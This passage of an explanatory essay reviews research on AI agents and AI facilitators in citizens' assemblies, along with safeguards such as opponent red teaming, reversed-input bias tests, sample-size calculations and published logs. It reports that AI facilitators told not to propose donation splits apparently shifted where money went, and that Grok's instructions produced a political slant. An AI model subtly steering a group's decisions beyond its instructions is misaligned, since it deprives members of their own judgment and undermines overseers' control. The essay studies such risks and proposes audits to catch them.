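Flechtner's evidence suggests that AI agents also deliberate differently from people. He draws on 1,320 simulated discussions, each among five agents, on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents' discussions were about as respectful and well reasoned as people's, scoring 2.94 on a four-point scale of discussion quality against 2.98 for a human comparison group. But the agents began with about a third of the diversity of views in the real assemblies. Their Deliberative Reason Index rose by about 0.03, compared with 0.10 for people,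 and it fell on some ethically contested topics, such as a Swedish city's policy on begging.

Giving the agents personalities based on real members' survey answers made them more diverse than the human groups, but did not improve the index. That test had only 60 discussions, and the models he used, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, have since been replaced by newer ones. Even so, the result is a poor basis for letting agents take people's seats. If an assembly wants to include people who can't attend, a short interview on the topic would probably represent them better than an agent working from general notes.

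### Keeping members at the keyboard

Other projects leave people in charge of the writing. Finland's Citizens' Assembly on Energy Consumption, held in winter 2025, tried several ways of using generative AI to help produce its written statement. Jäske, Kulha and colleagues say in *Supporting Citizens' Assemblies with AI Tools* that such tools could help members draft questions for experts and then summarize, prioritize and edit the arguments for the statement. The University of Turku team surveyed participants and facilitators and observed the process to find out what worked and how to divide the labor. Their abstract does not report what participants or facilitators thought, and it mentions no comparison with an assembly that wrote its statement without AI.

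The tasks in the Finnish pilot carry different risks. If AI suggests a poor question for an expert, members can ignore it, and the expert answers in front of everyone. Prioritizing arguments is much riskier, because an argument that ends up low on the list may never reach the statement. Editing can also change what a statement means. Models changed the meaning of student essays even when researchers asked them only to correct the grammar.

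*Agora* reverses the roles in the Habermas Machine. People write the policy, and a model predicts how much each of 90 interviewed Americans would support it. Users can play recordings of the interviewees explaining their views, then revise the policy and see whether the predicted support changes. About 82% of the predictions matched positions the interviewees had already stated.

In a test with 44 students, those who could hear the recordings wrote statements that acknowledged more viewpoints than those who saw only the predicted levels of support. The students worked alone, with a $50 bonus for the proposals that won the most support, so they were practicing finding a compromise, not deliberating. But they wrote every sentence themselves, and those with the recordings heard the interviewees explain their reasons in their own voices.

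## AI facilitators that take part in the discussion

A facilitator is present while a group reaches its conclusion but doesn't write that conclusion. Human facilitators keep time, bring in quiet people, and sometimes recap or question what members have said. Software can now do all of these jobs, but some are much more likely than others to steer the group.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, separate process interventions, which structure a discussion, from content interventions, which add the facilitator's own judgments or information. They count summarizing as process. A stricter definition of process is more useful for spotting contamination. It would include queues, time limits and prompts to quiet members, which work the same way whatever people are saying. It would exclude summaries, probing questions and devil's advocacy (arguing against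 the view a group is settling on), because these respond to what members said and put new words in front of them.

### What human moderators do to a vote

Human moderators, the obvious comparison for AI facilitators, aren't always neutral. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, tested how much a partisan moderator matters. In 2007, 107 Yale students discussed the requirements of their politics course in 24 small groups, then voted by secret ballot. The vote was binding, and the students didn't know they were in an experiment.

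Each group's moderator, a graduate student, read out three short scripted statements, at the beginning, middle and end of the discussion. Some scripts were neutral and others supported one option. Moderators who read the partisan scripts also nodded or shook their heads as students spoke.

On the writing assignments, 17% of students with neutral moderators chose the less popular option, and support for it was 20.5 points higher when the moderator argued for it (95% confidence interval about 4 to 37 points). The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats students in the same group as independent. On the exams, moderators who argued for the unpopular option reduced support for the popular one by 19.8 points. The moderators said the script made them feel paralyzed, so moderators speaking freely might have had more influence.

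Evidence from outside the classroom is mixed. *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2006) studied a national discussion of economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe, in which leaders were randomly assigned to groups. Spada and Vreeland report that the leader's identity explained more than a third of the variation in outcomes, and that opinions moved toward the leader's views. But Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues found no evidence that facilitators influenced the results when a representative sample of Tanzanians discussed how to spend the country's gas revenue.

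Training may explain the difference. James Fishkin, one of the Tanzania researchers, developed Deliberative Polling, which surveys people before and after small-group discussions and trains moderators not to express opinions. Moderators who keep their opinions to themselves seem to have much less effect than those who take a side.

In some groups, Spada and Vreeland also limited students to one minute at a time and let nobody speak twice until everyone had had a chance to speak. This rule raised support for the less popular option by about 17 points in the vote on writing assignments, but had no significant effect in the vote on exams. The rule is neutral on coursework, but it may have given a small minority more of a hearing. Procedural moderation can therefore change a result too, though members can see the rule and object to it.

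### Moderation by queue and timer

The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform runs video discussions without a human moderator. Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues (2023) call it self-moderating in *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators*. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* reports that more than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025, usually in groups of 8 to 15. Its main attraction is scale. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes the hope that many more people could deliberate themselves, instead of only hearing about others who did.

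The software does the following:

- Members click a button to join a queue that everyone can see, and each speaker gets 45 seconds. Another member can interrupt for 15 seconds, during which the speaker's clock stops.
- After 20 seconds of silence, everyone gets a prompt to speak. Someone who hasn't spoken for about three minutes gets a private one.
- Any member can call an anonymous vote on moving to the next topic. If the group never agrees to move on, the software usually ends the topic after 120% of its allotted time.
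- The software flags possible abuse, polls the other members about it and passes the result to a human supervisor.

The facilitator doesn't summarize, check facts or take positions, and it has no persona that members might defer to. The designers also considered a weighted queue that would have shared speaking time slightly more equally, but early tests showed a preference for the simple queue, which is easier to follow.

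Herne and Grönlund's *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?* describes the best test of this approach, a Finnish trial from November 2023. The researchers randomly assigned 671 people to discuss proposals on drug policy and fuel taxes in groups of about ten, either face-to-face with a human moderator, on Zoom with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform without one. In all three formats, people learned about the issues, became less polarized and changed their opinions in the same direction. The size of the changes differed slightly, but Herne and Grönlund conclude that the format did not affect the outcome overall. A later trial in Nepal, which used only audio and had more technical problems, produced mostly similar results.

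This is good evidence that a queue and a clock can replace a neutral moderator without changing the results much. It is weaker evidence that they change nothing, because a trial with 671 people in three formats could easily miss a small difference. Everyone also received the same briefing materials and could question experts. If these caused most of the change in opinion, any moderator would have had little influence.

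### How opinions move on the platform

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) examined who changed their minds as well as whether the average moved. It compared participants in two large events held with Meta, one on the metaverse in 2022 and one on generative AI in 2023, with people who only answered the surveys. Co-authors Lodewijk Gelauff and Ashish Goel helped develop the platform.

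The main measure, Kendall's rank correlation, compares pairs of people. Suppose Maria supports a proposal more strongly than Tom before the discussion. Afterwards, she may still be the stronger supporter, or they may have switched places. The measure is the share of pairs that kept their order minus the share that switched. In 2022 it was typically 0.248 for people who deliberated and 0.296 for the comparison group, which means that about 62% and 65% of pairs kept their order. The difference is small, but deliberation reshuffled people more on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and on 41 of 44 in 2023.

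In 2022 disagreement grew on 28 of the 71 questions among people who deliberated, but on only two in the comparison group, so discussion did not simply push everyone toward agreement either. This is reassuring about one kind of steering, drift toward a bland middle. But the rank measure can't detect a uniform push. If something about the event moved every participant one point toward a proposal, all the pairs would keep their order.

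Goyal and colleagues also analyzed 116 groups from a 2021 event with American colleges. An AI model rated 6,232 statements as opposing a proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). When the average statement in a group was one point more supportive, the group's opinion moved about 1.6 points further toward the proposal on a scale from 0 to 10. Members who said nothing on the topic moved about 1.2 points further. The link was stronger when speakers gave examples or anecdotes, but not when their arguments were new.

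These are correlations, and some members may have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then spoken accordingly. But if speakers do influence silent members, it matters a lot who gets to speak. Three enthusiasts who rejoin the queue whenever it is empty could sway a group even though the software treats everyone equally.

### Groups that run themselves

In *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, the British think tank Demos describes a trial in which 41 residents of Camden, in London, discussed adult social care over three online sessions. A trained facilitator led some discussions. In others, residents mostly ran the discussion themselves, and software prompted people who hadn't spoken.

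At first some of the self-run groups sat in silence, but they improved with practice. Across the sessions, 83% to 93% of participants agreed that they had opportunities to share their ideas. Several found the 10-to-15-minute discussions too long, and one said that two others had hardly spoken because they seemed nervous. Demos concluded that it was still unclear whether groups could do without human facilitators.

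The survey figures are hard to interpret because Demos doesn't report the corresponding figures for the discussions with a trained facilitator. A nervous member who gets a prompt on the screen may also say nothing and still agree that she had an opportunity to speak. A good human facilitator might notice that she is nervous and ask her an easy question first.

### Adding arguments the group has missed

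The Stanford platform goes slightly beyond procedure when its prompts include the group's least-discussed arguments. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a more active version of this idea in two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, who held ten-minute discussions in groups of four or five. In some groups, ArgumentBot posted an argument that nobody had raised. It began with "Have you considered" and added a short explanation that two of the researchers had prepared. The bot widened the range of arguments, even when the researchers disclosed that it was an AI.

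In both systems people approve the wording in advance, and the software chooses only which argument to show and when. That removes the danger of invented facts and slanted phrasing. The choice still isn't neutral, because raising the least-discussed argument helps whichever side the group has neglected. This sometimes corrects an oversight, but when the group has ignored an argument because it is weak, the prompt gives it more attention than it deserves.

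The Stanford designers' software randomly skips some prompts so that they can estimate how well the prompts get people to speak. They could use the same random skips to test whether prompts about particular arguments also change opinions.

### Recaps, questions and a $7,200 donation

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed test of AI facilitators that respond to content. In the study, 879 people in groups of three divided real donations totaling $7,200 among charities. In each of three rounds, members privately split a budget among three charities, discussed it by text for five minutes, then privately split it again. Groups whose members agreed more had more influence over the final payout, so they had a reason to seek agreement.

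One experiment, with 204 people, compared three AI models that had only a short instruction to help the group agree on an exact split. The other, with 675 people, used one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared three conditions:

- Some discussions had no facilitator.
- Some had a summarizing facilitator, which recapped members' views and suggested next steps. Its instructions prohibited it from proposing numbers or adding ideas.
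- Some had a questioning facilitator, which stepped in when it detected a problem, such as a silent member or quick agreement without reasons. Its instructions prohibited it from leading, persuading or introducing ideas.

Each group went through all three conditions in random order.

| Average per discussion | No facilitator | Summarizing AI | Questioning AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before discussion (0 to 100) | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
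| Agreement after discussion (0 to 100) | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Words written by the three members | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words written by the AI | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Inequality in number of messages (variance) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Neither facilitator significantly improved agreement, but there was little room for improvement because at least half of the groups without a facilitator ended in complete agreement. Participation was no more equal with an AI present, and members sent slightly fewer messages. The models in the smaller experiment produced an even larger share of the conversation. GPT-5 mini wrote an average of 579 words per discussion, while the three members together wrote about 100.

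Yet when participants compared the three rounds at the end, they clearly preferred having an AI facilitator. Across the two types of facilitator, the reason they gave most often was inclusion, with comments such as "made sure everyone was heard." Parisi and colleagues call this an illusion of inclusion. A facilitator that acknowledges everyone's point can make a discussion feel fairer without changing who talks. But participants' ratings straight after each round barely differed between conditions, so the preference may depend on asking them to choose. Parisi and colleagues suggest that novelty may also contribute.

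### Did the facilitators steer the money?

The facilitators seemed to change where some of the money went. Members gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarizing one. Each round had three charities, so the average share was a third of the budget, and a drop of 5.5 points would be about a sixth of that. In the smaller experiment, Gemini's groups gave more to an animal welfare charity than unfacilitated groups did, but those unfacilitated groups came from the other experiment.

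Parisi and colleagues propose an explanation based on reading the transcripts. Facilitators often restated the splits that members had suggested, including unusual ones. People's estimates tend to shift toward a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. Repetition by a supposedly neutral facilitator may also make an odd proposal look more legitimate.

For example, suppose two members want to give a charity 30% and the third wants to give it nothing. In an ordinary chat, the others might not respond to the zero, but a recap that lists all three proposals gives it the same standing as the other two. If the group then looks for a midpoint by averaging the listed numbers, the charity gets 20%, even though the AI never proposed a number. This could realistically happen, since the summarizing facilitator's instructions included offering to look for a midpoint.

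There are several reasons for caution about this result:

- Parisi and colleagues label the steering analysis exploratory. They planned the sample size to detect changes in agreement, not shifts in money for particular charities.
- With nine charities and two facilitators, there were 18 comparisons, and chance alone would make about one of them look significant at the usual 5% level. The drop for the women's fund was stronger than that (p < 0.001). But if the test treated each person's split as independent, it overstated the certainty, because members of a group influence one another.
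- Shifts were larger for charities that people disagreed about more. That fits the anchoring explanation, since disagreement produces more unusual proposals. But noisier data also produce larger differences by chance.
- The questioning facilitator moved the women's fund further than the summarizing one did, although recaps were the summarizer's main job. Asking people to justify their choices might have affected the result in some other way.

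The shift probably happened, and anchoring is a plausible explanation for it. No one has yet tested that explanation directly by having the same AI give recaps with and without the members' numbers.

The experiment still suggests that instructions may not be enough to keep facilitators from influencing the outcome. The organizers prohibited the facilitators from suggesting allocations, as a careful assembly would, but the facilitators may have shifted the money anyway. The shift was much smaller than the one Spada and Vreeland's partisan moderators caused, though a share of a budget and a share of votes aren't directly comparable. It was also harder to notice, because a donor who reads an accurate recap has nothing to object to, whereas a student whose moderator argues for a final paper knows which side the moderator is on.

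Parisi and colleagues did not include a human facilitator, so recaps from a person might have caused the same shifts. Their groups were strangers who typed to each other for five minutes, and most began without strong conflicts. A longer discussion could give members time to question an anchor, or the facilitator time to repeat it.

### When the group has a fact to find

AI facilitators look more useful when members hold different pieces of information. Psychologists study this situation with hidden-profile tasks, in which the best option becomes clear only if members share information that only they have. Groups usually do badly because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

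Alsobay and colleagues gave 281 groups of five a task like this. Members had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. All the facts together favored one city, Eldoron, but each member's information sheet favored another, Myloria. Some groups had no facilitator, and some saw a single message encouraging people to share information. Others had a human facilitator or OpenAI's GPT-4o. The human facilitators were untrained participants with the same basic instructions as the AI, and neither they nor the AI knew anything about the cities.

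| Facilitation | Every member added a new fact | Group chose the best city | Best city if the group had counted the facts it raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 31% | 60% |
| One message | 44% | 21% | 48% |
| Human | 47% | 30% | 47% |
| AI | 61% | 23% | 63% |

Groups with an AI facilitator raised about three more of the 30 available facts than groups with no facilitator, and about 2.5 more than groups with a human one. The AI addressed a member directly in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators.

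The two teams measured different things, so this result can be consistent with Parisi's finding that participation was no more equal. Parisi and colleagues counted messages in groups of three whose members all had the same information, while Alsobay and colleagues looked at whether each member of a group of five contributed something new. A quiet member can contribute an important fact while still sending fewer messages than the others.

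None of this improved the decisions. Groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the best city, and those with the AI did no better than those left alone. Many groups raised enough facts to favor Eldoron but still chose Myloria, apparently because they gave more weight to facts about the city they already liked. Like the mock jurors who changed their votes after deliberation but not their view of the evidence, these groups heard the information but did not change how they interpreted it.

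### A facilitator that raised accuracy

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result from 138 groups of three. Each group had to choose the best of three job candidates, defined as the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Members had some of each candidate's ratings in common and held others privately.

The facilitator, which used GPT-5, did not see the ratings. Each time someone sent a message, one copy of the model scored how helpful three responses would be: a summary, a prompt to a quiet member, and a devil's advocate argument for another candidate. If the best score was above 70 out of 100, another copy wrote that response. In some groups everyone saw the facilitator's messages, and in others each member had a private facilitator.

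Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) unanimously chose the correct candidate. With each kind of AI facilitator, 26 of 46 groups did (56.5%). The improvement for the two AI conditions combined was 24 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 7 to 41). Groups with a shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the correct candidate, compared with 1.7 for groups without a facilitator. Groups with private facilitators didn't reveal significantly more, but they spent less time repeating what everyone already knew.

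The two experiments differ in ways that could explain why only one improved decisions. Córdova's system chose when to speak and could argue against an early consensus, while Alsobay's posted every 90 seconds. Córdova's task was also easier because members began with information that pointed to different candidates, which gave them reason to disagree from the start. All of Alsobay's members initially favored the same wrong city.

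An assembly whose members have all read the same slanted briefing is more like Alsobay's groups. No member would start with a reason to doubt the favored option, and a facilitator that only encourages people to talk may not give them one.

Córdova's measure also rewards agreement, because a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate. The odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high in facilitated groups. Some of the gain may therefore come from persuading a last holdout, which helps when the majority is right. On a jury, the same pressure could persuade a juror with a reasonable doubt to convict.

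Making the facilitator private did not improve accuracy. Members rated the shared facilitator higher on seven of eight questions, and some members with private facilitators disliked that everyone received different messages. This matters for an assembly because members cannot contest messages they cannot see.

### Why a right answer changes the result

Córdova's groups had a correct candidate to choose, so a facilitator that moved more of them toward that candidate helped by definition. But there was no correct amount to give the Global Fund for Women. If a facilitator changes the amount it receives, nobody can show that the new split is better, and the change counts as steering unless the members' own reasons explain it.

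The tasks also differ in what a facilitator can contribute. If one member knows that a candidate has an exceptional publication record, prompting that member to speak gives the group information it lacked. Parisi's participants all had the same descriptions of the charities, so a recap could change how much attention each proposal received but could not reveal a hidden fact. Córdova and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether their facilitator would help without a decisive fact or a correct answer.

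In the hiring task, for example, a devil's advocate that questions an early favorite gives members a reason to check their information, and the facts eventually limit how far the argument can sway them. In a discussion about whether to admit more refugees, the same software would argue for whichever side was losing. Members might benefit from hearing the argument, but the AI would be taking part in a political dispute, and its wording could decide how strong that side looked.

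Juries fall between these cases. A defendant either committed the act or didn't, but nobody can check the verdict against a known answer, and all the jurors heard the same evidence. They may still remember different parts of it, so a facilitator could help them pool what they remember. But they must also judge whether the remaining doubt is reasonable, and a recap or a devil's advocate could steer that judgment.

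Most assembly questions mix facts and values. On a proposal to close a street to cars, one member may know when delivery trucks arrive and another may know which parking spaces disabled residents use. An AI facilitator could help bring out these facts first. When members begin weighing shopkeepers' income against children's safety, the organizers could switch it off, keeping only the speaking queue and timer. Nobody has tested this arrangement, and the two stages will overlap, because members often discover what they care about while arguing over the facts.

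## Procedures for admitting an AI tool and checking what it did

An assembly that wants to switch off its AI facilitator once members start weighing values has to decide that before it meets and give someone the authority to do it. Organizers have little guidance or experience to draw on. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, a May article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Weinberg (2026) points out that election technology has international monitoring norms, while AI for deliberation has no established standard or certification scheme. Of the 50 cases in the OECD's *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation*, 32 were pilots or one-off projects. Researchers have tested only a few of the safeguards below, and the rest are recommendations.

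### Who chooses and runs the tool

Whoever chooses an AI tool usually also decides who writes its instructions and who may inspect it. In an assembly, this is often the commissioning authority, which may be a council with a stake in the answer. Weinberg writes that public bodies have few technical staff, so vendors interpret their specifications liberally, and that officials routinely waive their right to audit the software or make poor use of that right. The vendor can also later change how the software behaves or discontinue it.

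The OECD's *What can governments do?* advises governments to sign contracts that let them leave, keep their data and connect the tool to other systems. Open software also helps, though the OECD warns that the label "open source" can mislead when applied to AI. A developer can publish an AI system's code, training data or weights (the numbers a model learns in training) without publishing the rest. Open weights are still valuable, because anyone can run the same model again after the vendor stops offering it. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*, the July 2026 paper by Chwalisz and colleagues, favors public models such as Spain's ALIA, but concedes that they might be expensive and perform worse at first.

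Even a published method isn't enough if one party runs the server. *Rules Before Oracles* (Syed, Zanker and Silaghi, 2026) considers online votes with more submitted arguments than anyone will read, where software picks the few that each voter sees. It proposes replacing the AI model with a published rule that uses only endorsements and the links between arguments, not the meaning of the text. Anyone with the data can then recompute the list and see why an argument appeared. In about 17,000 runs with simulated voters, the lists covered nearly as many of the available reasons as the best possible selection, falling short by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the server's operator would still decide which endorsements enter the database and whose arguments quietly stop appearing. The paper therefore proposes giving every participant a copy of the data and having each person's computer apply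 the rule.

An assembly could divide these powers more simply. The commissioning authority would pay, an oversight board of people with opposing views would choose among tools that had passed the tests below, and an independent operator would run the chosen tool. In a trial, the judge could choose in open court after hearing both sides. The assembly's arrangement fails if the authority packs the board with its friends, and there seems to be no evidence on whether it leads to less slanted tools.

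### Giving the tool one task

A written task, such as "find passages in the briefing papers," keeps a tool from giving advice and defines what testers should check. Without one, a member who asks a briefing tool what closing a street would cost can go on to ask whether closing it is a good idea. Courts already limit tools in this way when they give jurors a device that only displays exhibits.

A limit on an AI facilitator is stronger when the software enforces it. Parisi and colleagues instructed their facilitators not to suggest how to divide a donation, yet one charity's share fell by 5.5 percentage points. Córdova and colleagues went beyond instructions by withholding the job candidates' ratings from their facilitator, though it could still learn any ratings that members mentioned.

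Organizers can also undermine the limit by defining the task too broadly. An instruction to "summarize the discussion" requires the model to decide what matters. Asking it to "list every point that any member made, with the number of people who made it" leaves it less to decide. No researcher seems to have compared a narrow AI tool with a general one in an assembly, so the case for this safeguard rests mainly on court practice.

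### Letting opponents inspect it

The people a slanted source would hurt are the most likely to notice the slant. Organizers can therefore give each side a working copy of the tool, its sources and instructions, and time to ask it hostile questions. The OECD notes that citizens, researchers and civil society groups already challenge AI models this way, which is called red teaming.

Inspecting a tool's instructions can matter a lot, because the abortion slant in X's Grok feature came from its instructions. But a slant learned in training isn't written in any document that opponents can read. A vendor may also refuse to disclose its instructions, or change them after the inspection. Organizers can guard against changes by fixing the version in the contract and asking the tool the same test questions on the morning of each meeting.

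The sides can also abuse the process by flooding the collection with their own material. In simulations by Syed and colleagues, a flood of similar arguments cut the share of available reasons that voters saw from 0.81 to 0.34. With an adjustment for the number of different authors behind the arguments, the share still fell to 0.44. An assembly can simply cap the number of pages each side submits.

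Vetting by opposing sides also doesn't help people who have no organized side. Shopkeepers and cyclists may have associations, but people who work nights on Mill Street probably don't, so the board has to assign someone to look for missing groups. Oversight boards are a familiar part of citizens' assemblies, but no experiment seems to have tested whether they make an AI tool less slanted.

### Changing the model and reversing the inputs

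Testers can find some of the slant that opponents can't detect by reading the documents if they change one thing at a time and compare the results. Suppose a summarizer receives 30 comments about a bus lane, 20 in favor and 10 against, and gives supporters 75% of its words. The testers then rewrite every comment to take the opposite position, so 20 now oppose the lane. An even-handed tool would give opponents 75%. If it gives them only 60%, it favors the lane. Testers can also shuffle the order of comments, or keep the words the same and change the speaker's apparent age or nationality.

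An audit's comparisons should depend on the tool's role. The audit questions in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) include whether an AI translator serves some groups of citizens better than others, whether it alters some ideas more than others, and whether an AI facilitator intervenes more often on certain ideas, which testers can check by counting its interventions.

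Running the same comments through several models shows which points a person should check against the transcript. For example, three models might mention disabled parking when the fourth doesn't. But agreement among models doesn't prove they are right, because they can share a blind spot, as the models in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* did for unusual opinions.

Weinberg proposes that, at this stage, independent testers check whether a summarizer preserves dissenting and rare contributions about as often as people who summarize without AI. A tool that failed could not be used in public deliberation. This is a good rule, but applying it now would require first paying people to summarize the same transcripts.

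This kind of testing has the strongest research behind it of all the safeguards. Researchers have used swapped terms and scripted users to expose slant in many models, but they have mostly tested general models, and their results don't carry over to a tool with its own sources and instructions. A reversed comment may also sound unnatural, since some arguments have no direct opposite. If the vendor updates its model after the test, the results are out of date.

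### How many groups a test needs

Reading a tool's output can reveal a slant, but not whether the slant changes what groups decide. That takes a comparison of groups with and without the tool, and the number of groups needed in each set is

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest shift worth detecting, and σ is the standard deviation of groups' decisions. The value z₁ = 1.96 sets significance at 5%, so a tool with no effect would cause a false alarm 5% of the time. The value z₂ = 0.84 sets power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a shift as large as δ. The factor of 2 accounts for chance variation in both sets of groups.

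If δ is the 5.5-point drop in the donation experiment and σ is 20 points, the number of groups needed in each condition is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 5.5² ≈ 207.3. The test therefore needs 208 groups with the tool and 208 without it, or 4,160 people at tables of ten.

The calculation counts groups because members influence one another. Ten people who talk until they settle on the same figure provide little more information than one person would. A single assembly therefore has far too few groups:

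| Groups with the tool (and as many without) | Smallest shift with an 80% chance of detection | Chance of detecting a 5.5-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 points | 7% |
| 10 | 25 points | 9% |
| 50 | 11 points | 28% |
| 100 | 8 points | 49% |
| 208 | 5.5 points | 80% |

An assembly of 100 people at ten tables could give the tool to five tables. It would have a 7% chance of detecting the shift, compared with a 5% false-alarm rate, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be almost no evidence that the shift was absent. The formula slightly overstates the chance of detection for so few groups. Organizers have to rely on tests across many groups before the assembly meets.

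The standard deviation of 20 points is an assumption that a pilot would have to check. If it were 10 points, 52 groups in each set would be enough, while 30 points would require about 467. Halving the shift that testers want to detect quadruples the number of groups needed. An assembly also votes on many recommendations, and if testers check 20 of them and want to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, they need about 395 groups in each set.

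Researchers need fewer groups if each one deliberates both with and without the tool. If a group's two results have a correlation of 0.5, 104 groups can replace the 416. But a group's first discussion of a question will influence its second, and its decisions on two different questions may be only weakly correlated. Parisi and colleagues used this kind of design to look for changes in agreement. By their formula, the experiment with 675 people needed 264 groups for an 80% chance of detecting an effect, but only 225 finished, which reduced that chance to about 73%.

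Even a large test can miss steering. A facilitator that repeats extreme proposals might push some groups' decisions up and others' down, leaving the average unchanged, so testers should also compare the spread of decisions. They should use questions close to the assembly's own, because a tool can be neutral on charities but slanted on housing.

Someone also has to decide how large a shift is tolerable, and statistics can't settle that. An assembly that divides a budget in proportion to members' preferences might accept a shift of two percentage points, but when a recommendation needs 80% support, the same shift can decide whether it passes.

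### Safeguards while members are meeting

#### Showing the output to everyone

Showing every answer and recap to all members lets them challenge mistakes. It also avoids a problem Weinberg describes, in which members who receive material tailored to their background end up arguing from different sets of facts.

The best evidence on visibility is the comparison of shared and private facilitators by Córdova and colleagues. But their task had a right answer and the facilitator wasn't slanted, so the experiment doesn't show whether visibility protects a group from steering. It may not, since members can see an accurate recap and still be swayed by it. Córdova and colleagues also cite earlier research in which private prompts worked better than public ones, perhaps because a public prompt embarrasses a quiet member. A sensible exception to a visibility rule would let the tool privately invite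 a person to speak without commenting on the subject.

#### Writing before reading

Members who write down what they think and what they heard before seeing the AI's version can notice where it differs. Assemblies in Japan have done something related with Cartographer, a program developed by the group Plural Reality. According to DemocracyNext, members listen to an expert, then individually answer the program's questions about what they think and what they don't yet understand. Each table reviews the results together on a large screen before the discussion starts.

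This method uses an AI program in the step meant to protect members from AI. Shutaro Aoyama, one of its developers, acknowledges the danger. He writes that transparency can expose deliberate bias, but that the order of questions and the language of summaries still shape what people think. He calls this failure "ventriloquism with good UX" (user experience), because people take the system's ideas for their own. Doing this step with pen and paper would avoid the problem.

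Writing first has only indirect evidence behind it, because nobody seems to have tested it against a slanted tool.

#### Having a person check each output

A checker who knows the transcript can catch invented facts and missing objections in an AI summary before members see it. Facilitators at the assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette reviewed summaries this way. The main weakness of this check is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without examining it. The OECD notes that many people see AI output as neutral, and that poorly trained officials may fail to flag incorrect results.

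Time pressure makes checking harder. Weinberg imagines a government putting 50,000 responses through an AI system in 48 hours to meet a deadline. At 30 seconds each, reading them all would take one person 417 hours, so nine people would have to read around the clock to finish in time. A checker who can't read the originals can judge only whether the summary sounds plausible.

Live facilitation is harder still, because the conversation would often move on before a human approved a message. The system built by Córdova and colleagues checked for new messages every ten seconds and discarded its draft if someone had posted while it was writing. Having people approve a fixed set of prompts in advance is more practical.

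Organizers can measure how many errors their checkers catch by planting some in the AI output they review. A checker who finds seven of ten planted errors is probably missing around three in ten real errors of the same kind. Checkers should also read a sample of the transcript before they see the summary, so that they don't start from the AI's version. The Department for Transport did not test whether the officials who reviewed its tool's output caught slant as well as errors.

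#### Letting members reject the tool

Enríquez and colleagues recommend making AI assistance optional instead of the default, and offering several options because a single recommendation can anchor members' judgment. The OECD wants governments to provide in-person or low-tech alternatives. Optional use and alternatives keep organizers from imposing a tool on members who distrust it, and an assembly with a low-tech alternative can also continue if the software fails.

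But a majority vote is a poor way to decide. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged a chatbot that agreed with them to be unbiased and one that disagreed to be biased, although the two were equally biased in opposite directions. If a tool leans toward the view of 28 members in a group of 40, those 28 may sincerely find it fair and outvote the other 12. It would be safer to let a quarter of the members suspend a tool until someone has checked their complaint. A minority could use this power to cause delays, but delays would do little harm if facilitators have cards and pens ready.

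Members' right to reject an AI tool has no practical effect if the schedule depends on the tool. If the agenda allows ten minutes for an AI summary and no time for members to write their own, they will keep the tool. So far this right is only a recommendation, and no studies have examined how often members use such a right or whether it changes outcomes.

### What a log can settle

After the meetings, organizers should publish which model and version they used, its instructions and sources, every output, who saw it, and what the human checkers changed. There is a partial precedent in the Netherlands, where the government has kept a public register of its algorithms since 2022, with guidance on how to object to decisions based on them.

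Weinberg would also show participants how the software categorized their contributions and let them flag misrepresentations. He argues that members should correct a summary before it goes to decision-makers. An error that someone finds in the log a month later may already have shaped a vote.

Even a complete log can go unread. If 100 members each ask a briefing tool five questions and receive 200-word answers, the answers alone come to 100,000 words, about the length of a novel. Somebody independent needs the time and money to examine the log, using questions fixed in advance, such as how often the tool put each side's arguments first. The operator might also leave things out of the log, so the oversight board should receive copies while the assembly is still meeting.

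The main limitation of a log is that it records what the tool produced, not what members would have decided without it. Comparing tables with and without the tool in one assembly would detect only a huge effect, but organizers could pool results across assemblies. With 20 tables in each assembly and the tool at half of them, about 21 assemblies would supply the 208 tables needed in each group. Organizers would have to assign tables at random, measure decisions before members from different tables meet, and use the same version of the tool throughout. They would also have to state in advance which direction counts as a shift, because an average across housing, climate and transport is meaningless otherwise. The many separate pilots that the OECD counted could contribute to such a comparison only if their organizers agreed on a common method.

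### Why jurors can't fill the gaps

American juries deliberate in secret, and Federal Rule of Evidence 606(b) protects much of that secrecy after the verdict. When someone challenges a verdict, jurors may not testify about what anyone said or did during deliberations, what affected anyone's vote, or how any juror reasoned. Under the rule's three exceptions, jurors may testify that prejudicial outside information improperly reached them, that someone improperly brought outside influence to bear on a juror, or that they made a mistake in filling out the verdict form.

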